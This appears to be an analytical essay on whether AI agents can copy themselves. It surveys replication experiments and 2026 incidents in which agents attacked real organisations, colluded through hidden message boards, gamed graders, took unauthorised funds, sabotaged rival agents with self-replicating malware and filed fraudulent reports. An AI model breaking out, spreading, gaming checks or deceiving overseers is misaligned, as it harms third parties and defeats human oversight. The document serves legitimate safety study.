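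Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is doomed, particularly for autonomous replication. The criticism is fair, because an agent that adapts may do something nobody has described. But making replication a research category left a smaller gap than it might seem, since the category covers only replication that doesn't use abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere. An agent that spreads by breaking into computers would fall under cybersecurity, which OpenAI still tracks. The gap mainly concerns agents that spread by other means, such as paying for servers with the proceeds of fraud.

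Anthropic's reasons were more general, and none was specific to replication. Announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said its ability thresholds were more ambiguous than expected, because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. It added that governments had moved slowly and that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and requires a public risk report every three to six months.

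*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, had already complained that the policy no longer covered models copying out their own weights. It argued that Anthropic had moved from "containment", which includes keeping a model from escaping, to security alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* was more sympathetic to the 2026 rewrite, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. By the end of May, Anthropic (2026) had updated the policy three more times, and its summaries of those updates do not mention replication.

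New laws have brought back part of the old concern at OpenAI. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, lists loss of control as a risk. One example in the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity despite active countermeasures. The framework also sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. However, OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement, and still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

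In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the first signs of Astra's abilities, OpenAI announced that it would also revise the Preparedness Framework. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The proposal addresses the danger inside AI companies, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to put it into practice.

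## Can today's models copy themselves? The experiments

Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Self-replication is especially hard to test because nobody can responsibly release an agent onto other people's computers to see how far it gets. Researchers instead build a small imitation of the internet and decide which obstacles to put in it. Differences in those obstacles explain much of the disagreement between their results.

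Air and colleagues separate propensity (whether a system tries to replicate) from capability (whether it succeeds if it tries). Most of the experiments measure capability. Researchers tell an agent to copy itself and count how often it succeeds. The experiments differ mainly in how much of the job the agent has to do itself. On the open internet, an agent would have to find a suitable computer, buy access or break in, transfer its files there, start a working copy and keep that copy running.

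### Testing the skills one at a time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the skills needed for self-replication separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, April 2025) set 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, replicating onto new computers, and staying on those computers for a long time. It tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat.

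The models could start servers at cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, and they could copy model weights out past simple security. They had trouble with know-your-customer checks, in which a seller verifies who is buying, and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI's own summary also ranks the models as strongest at obtaining computers and weaker at replicating onto them and keeping access. One of the harder tasks asked an agent to place a copy of itself on another machine in a network and then tested whether the copy could do the same.

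The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The score is generous because it measures the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model scores 50 percent when only 6.7 percent of its attempts succeed. An agent that needed five skills in a row, and scored 50 percent on each, would complete all five about 3 percent of the time, even with ten tries at each.

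Allowing an agent ten tries is reasonable for technical steps, but not for steps that involve a wary person or company. An agent that fails to install software loses a few minutes and can start again. If it shows a seller a bad identity document, it may lose the account and perhaps alert the seller.

AISI did not claim that a model that can do each task separately could also do the whole job. Errors have more chances to accumulate in a long job, because each step starts from the state the previous one left. But an agent that can choose its own route can avoid steps it is bad at. For example, an agent that breaks into computers doesn't need to pass an identity check.

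AISI's later measurements rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, so the models of early 2025 are a poor guide to current ones. The weaknesses *RepliBench* found are still informative because later experiments mostly tested other skills. Those experiments gave agents computers to copy themselves to, or to break into, and stopped once the copies were running. Researchers have therefore learned much more about how well agents install themselves than about whether they can pay for a server or keep a copy running for a month.

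### Copying onto a machine that is already open

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced that two open-weight models had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. Agents built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50 percent of trials, and agents built on Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 succeeded in 90 percent. Google and OpenAI had recently published reassuring results on self-replication for stronger models, including Gemini 1.0 and o1.

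The two sets of results are compatible because the tests involved different tasks. The Fudan researchers gave their agents a scaffold, told them to replicate and counted a run as a success if a separate copy was working at the end. As Air and colleagues point out, the agents already had direct access to the computer they were copying to. They didn't have to break into anything, pay for anything or persuade anybody.

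Critics called the first study crude. It included few trials, and the task took about 30 steps of ordinary command-line work, which language models were already good at. The agents also fell well short of METR's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, which requires an agent to obtain its own resources. Others pointed out that computer viruses had been copying themselves for decades without AI.

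The comparison with viruses is a fair reply to the "red line", but it misses part of the result. A virus copies a small program that is ready to run, while the agents had to get a large model working in a new place. They sometimes hit errors and worked around them, which even a critic of the study conceded. This ability is real but modest, and a junior system administrator does the same work when moving a program to a new server.

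In March 2025 the Fudan group followed up with a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. In it, 11 of 32 systems copied themselves, including one with only 14 billion parameters. A model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70 percent of its trials. The figure of 11 out of 32 depends on which systems the researchers chose, so it isn't a general success rate. More recent models would probably have produced a higher figure.

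The study's most useful result was that this step needed neither a frontier model nor a data centre. By spring 2025, then, an agent running on a fairly small open-weight model could copy itself to a machine it already controlled. An agent that criminals launched on rented servers would have that control at least until the money for the servers ran out.

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have also studied models' propensity to copy themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines copying under threat of termination, among other risks. An earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025), which Air and colleagues cite, gave agents access to a computing cluster and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate.

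Cluster-management software is designed to start extra copies of a program, so agents with access to it face almost no technical obstacle to copying themselves. The result is therefore evidence about what models are inclined to do when copying is easy, but it tells us little about whether they could overcome serious technical obstacles.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the first experiment that combined breaking into a computer with copying a model onto it. In May 2026 they reported on more than 1,000 runs. In a typical run, an agent received a single instruction to break into a target machine and set up a copy there, then worked without human help. A run counted as successful if the new copy answered a request from the researchers.

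The most quoted result is the rise from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. OpenAI's models went from 0 percent for GPT-5 to 33 percent for GPT-5.4 over seven months. Live Science quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considered this rise the new part of the study.

The two Claude figures come from 36 runs each, and the difference between them is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 2 to 18 percent for Opus 4 and 65 to 90 percent for Opus 4.6. It is less clear what the models got better at. Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got, and their counts for five of the models are below. All percentages exclude runs in which the model refused.

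| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Moved the model's files there | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen, 122 billion parameters | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Opus 4 already broke in every time, so the whole improvement came in the later steps, moving the files and then getting the copy to work. The jump from 6 to 81 percent is therefore evidence that Claude models became much better at installing large models on unfamiliar machines. It provides almost no evidence about whether they became better at hacking, because the targets were too easy to show a difference.

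The Claude and GPT agents were installing a Qwen model instead of their own. Air and colleagues treat the agents' scores as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they are as capable as Claude and GPT. That seems reasonable for the installation work, which would be similar for any model of that size.

#### What made the task easy

Air and colleagues built the targets themselves. Each was a web application with a single, easily exploited flaw and none of the layers of defence that a company would normally add. The applications also contained login details that real ones rarely expose, so an intruder could skip several steps usually needed to get from a flawed website to control of the computer behind it. The researchers told the agent the target's address, and the target had enough processing power, memory and disk space for the copy.

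In most runs, the attacker and the target were sealed-off parts of the same server. They communicated over a private connection, without the interruptions of a transfer between distant data centres.

Other features of the set-up also held the agents back. The researchers used general-purpose scaffolds and did not tune them or retrain any model for this task. The Qwen agents could not keep the whole job in memory, so after breaking in they had to start a second agent to do the copying. The 122-billion-parameter model took full control of the target in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15. Many later failures happened because agents ran out of memory or transfers timed out, which a better scaffold might prevent.

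The published rates are therefore higher than these models would achieve against defended computers, and may be lower than they could achieve on the same targets with better support. Anyone trying to release such an agent deliberately would supply that support, but would still face the defences that the experiment left out.

#### Refusals

Excluding refusals raises some models' success rates substantially. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen refused 77 of its 124 runs, and its success rate falls from 19 to 7 percent if refusals count as failures. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its rate falls from 33 to 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 4 of 40 runs, so its rate falls less, from 81 to about 72 percent.

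Excluding refusals gives a better estimate of the model's ability, while counting them gives a better estimate of what would happen if someone gave the unmodified model this instruction once. Air and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent and varied with the wording of the task, so they would not stop a determined operator for long.

Refusals could matter for a spreading agent, though, in a way they do not for an ordinary hacking tool, because each copy receives the same instruction and can refuse it. When Air and colleagues told copies of the 122-billion-parameter model to attack a third target, the copies refused 327 of 421 times. If an operator had not removed the model's safety training, a chain of copies might end because one of them refused to continue.

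#### From one copy to the next

An AI agent can spread only if its copies can also replicate. Air and colleagues first tested this by saving the state of a machine after a successful run and starting a new attack from the copy. Excluding refusals, the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9 percent of runs from the first copy and 6 percent from the next. The copies had the same weights as the original and still found the target nearly every time at each stage. The rates fell partly because the targets differed and partly because the agents had to work with whatever set-up their predecessor had left.

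They then rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to an agent running on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen. The agent broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the third machine, and a further copy reached the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened. Each target had a different flaw, and the instruction contained nothing about how to exploit them. However, the researchers had listed each target's address in advance. They stopped the experiment at the fourth machine, while the last copy was still working.

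This result addresses the objection that the earlier results came from two parts of a single server, and it is the strongest demonstration so far that copies can continue the process. It is weaker evidence of how often they would. The model succeeded in a third of its single-target runs. If each step in the chain had the same chance of success, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

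That is a low rate for a single chain but could be enough for a population, since a copy that fails can try again. Three attempts with a one-in-three chance each give a 70 percent chance of at least one success. The experiment could not test whether a real agent would get three attempts, because its targets had no alarms. On a defended network, every failed break-in gives defenders a chance to notice.

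### Running on household devices

These experiments all needed powerful computers, as did other early work on AI worms, including an experiment in an isolated network that researchers in Toronto and Cambridge reported in June 2026. The shortage of powerful computers is the sceptics' best physical argument. Zhou and Freeman (2026), of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, tested in October whether an agent could manage without them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they concluded that small models may be only months away from replicating on cheap devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes.

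Researchers tested whether everyday devices can run a useful model by splitting a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 TV boxes, which they bought for about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory to run the model, but together they could. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

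That is one token every two and a half seconds, or about 34,000 tokens a day. If an agent writes 300 tokens per action, each action takes about 13 minutes. A 30-step copying job, like the one in Fudan's first study, would take more than six hours, not counting the time the model needs to read its input. It would probably take longer if the boxes were in 15 different homes and had to exchange data over the internet.

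A botnet, a network of hijacked devices under common control, can include a very large number of machines. A million of these boxes would make about 67,000 groups of 15, which together would produce 26,000 tokens a second, or 2.2 billion a day. That is enough for a large volume of scam messages, but it is at most about 0.02 percent of the tens of trillions of tokens that model providers handle each day.

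The total also makes the population look more capable than it is. The 67,000 agents are slow and run a mid-sized model, and they cannot be combined into one fast agent running a strong model. They could do many simple jobs in parallel, but each would be nearly useless for work that requires a long series of steps, such as breaking into a well-defended company while its staff respond.

A smaller model runs much faster but makes more mistakes. Saxton installed a model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, where it wrote about 13 tokens a second. It passed six of eight simple checks. In one of the two failures, Saxton gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control and asked for a light that was not on the list, and the model produced a command to switch the light on. Six prompts on one evening are slight evidence, but they illustrate the tradeoff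 on this hardware between running a fast, error-prone model on one cheap device and running a better but very slow model across many.

An agent that spreads across household devices would also have to cope with many kinds of hardware. Ordinary malware needs its author to prepare for each kind in advance, but Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator could work out how to use an unfamiliar device on its own. In Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running (that is, got a model to produce output) on eight of nine types of hardware.

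### Spreading between the devices

Anthropic separately tested whether an AI worm could spread between computers. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, cut them off from the internet and placed the worm on one. It had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Nolan reports that no other open-weight model completed every step. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

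Four successes in only five trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 38 and 96 percent, but they show that a model anyone can download can complete the task.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he said that Anthropic's own software launched the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had deliberately left the target machines accessible without a login.

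The first two points apply to nearly every capability test. Somebody has to start the first agent, and if the concern is that a criminal might release one, it is reasonable for the experimenter to play the criminal. Both points would be good objections to a claim that models spread of their own accord, but Anthropic's experiment was not designed to test that.

The open machines are a more serious problem because getting in is where most real attempts would probably fail. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman themselves describe their results as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

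The model that ran on the TV boxes was a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma, while the open-weight model that spread to all eight simulated devices was the larger GLM-5.2. Nobody has shown that a single model can both run on such devices and spread between them without help, which a replicator carrying its own weights would need to do.

#### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close soon. They measured how quickly small open-weight models had been improving and calculated that, at the same pace, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Small replicators that carry their own weights might be possible soon after. They expect such a population to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down. In a passage quoted by ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*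 (2026), they recommend making devices harder to break into and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay".

Evidence from outside Anthropic also supports the trend behind the forecast. Air and colleagues tested two successive Qwen models, each with 35 billion parameters. The older one never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while the newer one did so in 4 of 31. The older model took full control of the target 36 percent of the time, and the newer one 81 percent. Both models needed about the same hardware, so nearly all the gain came from better training.

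But the forecast concerns performance in Anthropic's simplified tests. If it comes true, a small model will be able to spread among eight machines that researchers have left open for it. Spread among real devices also depends on how many of them an agent can get into, and a trend in model ability isn't enough to predict that number. Even a mediocre model can easily get into an unprotected device, so the number may depend more on how well manufacturers secure cheap devices than on further progress in AI.

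#### Copies that learn from earlier ones

One of Anthropic's smaller results bears on the argument about selection. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The weights did not change, but each later copy started with advice from predecessors that had already tried the task.

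This is the clearest experimental evidence that a line of identical copies can improve, at least at a repeated task. It also weakens any estimate of spread that assumes a constant success rate. If the first copy on an unfamiliar type of device takes many attempts, it can write down what worked, and later copies may need only one. However, notes help only with problems that recur, and they cannot supply ability that the model lacks. Later copies would also receive any wrong advice in the notes.

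Improvement through changed weights is further off for large models. Hintze found that small language models can evolve in the full Darwinian sense, with mutation and selection, and can adapt to narrow niches. Selection also tended to lower their mutation rates. Unlike any living organism, a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, after which it copies itself perfectly and stops evolving. These populations might therefore stabilize after a period of change.

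Researchers have also tested self-copying prompts, which spread between other people's agents. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Cohen and colleagues in which such a prompt passed between applications built on language models. OpenAI also reported finding self-copying prompts in simulation in September 2026. These results show how well agents resist instructions hidden in what they read. They are sometimes counted with the other experiments, but a model could resist such instructions badly and still be unable to install anything.

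### The set-ups side by side

No experiment in the table required copies to get onto a defended target and then survive for weeks. The successes come mainly from tests on machines that were open or had simple flaws, so the rates in the last column can't be compared with one another.

| Experiment | Told to replicate? | Were the targets defended? | Whole chain or parts? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
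| Black and colleagues, 2025 | Told to do each task | Simple security and identity checks | Parts | Best model above 50% on 15 of 20 task families, with ten tries |
| Fudan University, 2024 and 2025 | Yes | No, agents already had access | Copying only | 11 of 32 systems in the larger study |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | No, but put under pressure | No, agents already had access | Copying only | More than half of the models tried |
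| Air and colleagues, single target, 2026 | Yes | No, one easy flaw each | Break-in, copying and start-up | 6% to 81% across three Claude models, without refusals |
| Air and colleagues, four countries, 2026 | Yes, once at the start | No, one easy flaw each | The same steps, three times in a row | One completed chain in 2 hours 41 minutes |
| Zhou and Freeman, TV boxes, 2026 | No spreading involved | Not applicable | Running a model only | 26 billion parameters on 15 boxes, 0.39 tokens a second |
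| Zhou and Freeman, simulated devices, 2026 | Yes | No, machines left open | Finding machines, copying and start-up | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in 4 of 5 trials |

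## Do agents break out or spread without being told to?

In most of the experiments above, researchers told the agent to copy itself. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into several outside organisations without any such instruction. But no published case involves an agent setting up lasting copies of itself beyond its developer's reach.

How much these incidents reveal depends on what people had asked the agents to do. In the most serious ones, researchers had told agents to attack a practice target, and the agents went on to attack real ones. Those agents already had permission to break into something, so their attacks are less surprising than a break-in by an agent that somebody had asked to look up statistics.

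### Agents told to attack a practice target

#### The Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

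Many of the exercises had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198.

Agents that were stuck found ways to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages and to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

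The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce their flags, but they had read the paper describing the exercises and expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained the flags. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

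The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI discovered them through a security alert on July 19. It began stopping the exercises that day, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and later locked away the research model's weights. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

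An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May. In early July, after the agents' traffic caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the software store and wiped an earlier board without recognising its importance. Agents had built a new board by July 8. The agent that started it later passed its findings to a newer agent that had the same exercise and a larger budget. The newer agent then directed hundreds of others.

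OpenAI had launched every agent in this episode, and none copied itself. Instead, a project spread among the agents through text that led those who read it to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. A few refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

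METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read themselves. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The main events are well supported because OpenAI and Hugging Face recorded them separately. The counts of what agents wanted or considered are less certain.

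#### Claude on the open internet

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs in which its models might have reached the internet during hacking exercises, and found three incidents in which the models had broken into outside organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

All four incidents happened in exercises from the same outside partner. Claude was asked to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

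| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
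| An internal research model | Broke into accounts at unrelated organisations | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this in depth |

Three incidents occurred in 141,000 runs, but that total includes every run in which a model might have had a connection. The rate was probably much higher among runs in which a model found a connection and could not solve the exercise any other way. The overall rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

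#### The same behaviour at a government institute

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, an alert about unusual traffic led AISI to the agents, and its staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

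One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. This resembles OpenAI's message board, but the model came from a different company, so such improvised cooperation is unlikely to be a quirk of one developer's training.

### Agents given ordinary work

#### Three coding agents on one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the task had nothing to do with hacking. Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a Python program on a shared server, each in a different target language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours per episode and ran 120 episodes with each model they tested.

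All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, locked each other out and deployed self-replicating malware against each other. Anthropic writes that it saw such turf wars consistently but does not give the share of episodes in which the malware copied itself.

It reports that the conflicts ended in a truce in 98 percent of episodes with Claude Mythos 5. In most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict did not end. Agents reached truces when they recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many then removed their malware, apologised and asked for a human to decide.

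The Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so the newer models were not simply more peaceful. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. This ended the fight, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

Anthropic did not test any remedy, such as telling the agents about each other at the start. The only evidence about what reduces the behaviour therefore comes from comparing models, and it is not possible to tell from that comparison which change in training was responsible.

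The agents wrote the malware as a weapon, and Anthropic does not report that any agent copied its own weights or files. The experiment is still the best evidence that self-replication can appear as a tactic without anyone suggesting it. Something kept undoing the work the agents were trying to finish, so a program that kept coming back was useful to them.

#### OpenAI's published cases

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. The earliest happened in January and most in May or June, but OpenAI often discovered or disclosed them months later.

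Some of these cases began with routine tasks. In June, an agent doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first rejected its request. In its reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. The automated grader marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring.

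On June 26, during a test task, another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to make a payment. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September. In the most recent case, on October 6, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings.

OpenAI marked the hospital-bed case as critical, along with another from June in which a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems. In mid-October, OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September.

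Outsiders uncovered at least one incident before OpenAI disclosed it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits from mid-May onwards. A group of researchers documented the activity. OpenAI had known about it for weeks and said it had not disclosed it because it resembled incidents the company had already shared. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such behaviour.

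An experimental agent linked to Alibaba had earlier come closer to earning an income. In December 2025 its developers reported that it had mined cryptocurrency during training without being asked. Mining turns computing power into money, which a self-supporting agent would need to do. But this agent used its developers' machines, which they could switch off.

Any count of incidents is unreliable because some are discovered late and companies choose which to disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list, leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

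### No lasting copies outside

None of these incidents is reported to have left a self-sustaining copy of an agent outside its developer's control. During the Hugging Face attack, the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, and only their commands and programs reached other machines. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) states that no agents left OpenAI's network, though an AI system generated that summary from press reports.

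Each intrusion by a Claude model involved a single agent, and Anthropic could stop serving the model behind it. AISI staff ended the runs and worked with GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left there. In Sourbut's terms, agents had broken out and broken in, but there was no full escape.

The agents at OpenAI had internet access, stolen credentials, several days and hundreds of collaborators. They used these to look for information about a grader. This is only weak evidence against the idea that capable agents will copy themselves as soon as they can. A copy on a rented server would not have helped them pass the exercise, and OpenAI was already supplying more agents than the attackers could coordinate.

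### Why the agents did it

#### Training that rewards results

One explanation is that training had rewarded these models for finishing tasks by whatever means worked. OpenAI found direct support for this in one of the training runs behind the research model, where agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during such a run. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, explains how this could happen. If the scoring program does not detect a cheat, it rewards the cheat anyway, which makes it more likely next time. The grader in the hospital-data case made this kind of mistake.

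Anthropic looked for a similar cause and did not find one. It focused on what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Examples appeared in training transcripts but did not become more frequent as training went on. Anthropic also found that more training on good conduct reduced the problem.

Impossible tasks clearly made the problem worse at OpenAI, where nearly all the exercises under discussion were ones its models had never solved. But they don't fully explain it. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

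#### A misread instruction

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

Researchers restarted the models partway through the original runs with altered evidence about whether the systems were real. When the evidence made it clearer that they were, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the same model that read each piece of evidence on its own were much more likely to recognise a real system. So Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly, but did not do so while it had a task to finish.

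A misunderstanding about what was allowed better explains the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it. Misunderstanding explains very little of what the agents at OpenAI did, because METR found that they often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

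#### An aim of the agent's own

An agent might also break out because it has a goal that nobody gave it, such as its own survival. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its incidents. METR found that agents at OpenAI often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from people.

The OpenAI agents also did not behave as if they valued their own survival. Some ran experiments that would probably crash them or ruin their own result, so that others could learn from the outcome. One agent with a large remaining budget concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

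But the agents did gather resources. METR used an AI system to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Nearly all were labeled as seeking information about the grader, and 66 as also having a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents would seek resources and protect themselves, and in this case the first prediction held up much better than the second.

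Some agents strayed far from their assigned tasks and worked for what they called the collective. Their training may explain this. OpenAI trains models to cooperate on shared tasks, and it thinks the unauthorised communication began as an extension of that cooperation. Still, a goal that agents pick up from each other can be as hard to control as one they started with.

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) mentions an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". The phrase suggests that the agent wanted independence, but it might have removed the rule only because the rule blocked a task.

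A test by Anthropic in a simulated AI laboratory provides better evidence that models sometimes act on their own objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, secretly spoiled an experiment it objected to and admitted this only when asked directly. The researchers had constructed the situation, and the model was resisting one piece of work, not trying to spread. But the result makes it hard to dismiss the third explanation altogether.

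#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions about what an agent would do if researchers changed its situation.

| Change | Training that rewards results | Misread instruction | Aim of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| State plainly that the target is real and off limits | Often continues | Stops | Continues if it expects nobody to notice |
| Reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible | Mostly stops | Little change | Little change |
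| Leave it running, with its access, after it has finished | Stops | Stops | Keeps gathering access or makes copies |

Anthropic's restarted runs come close to the first test and are evidence against a simple misreading by Mythos 5. OpenAI has begun to train models with rewards for stopping safely, which should provide evidence on the second. The incidents provide little evidence on the third. OpenAI's agents continued after they had their flags, but only because they did not expect the flags to be enough.

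Behaviour in a test may also differ from behaviour elsewhere. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This suggests the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but someone who deliberately releases an agent can choose a different setting.

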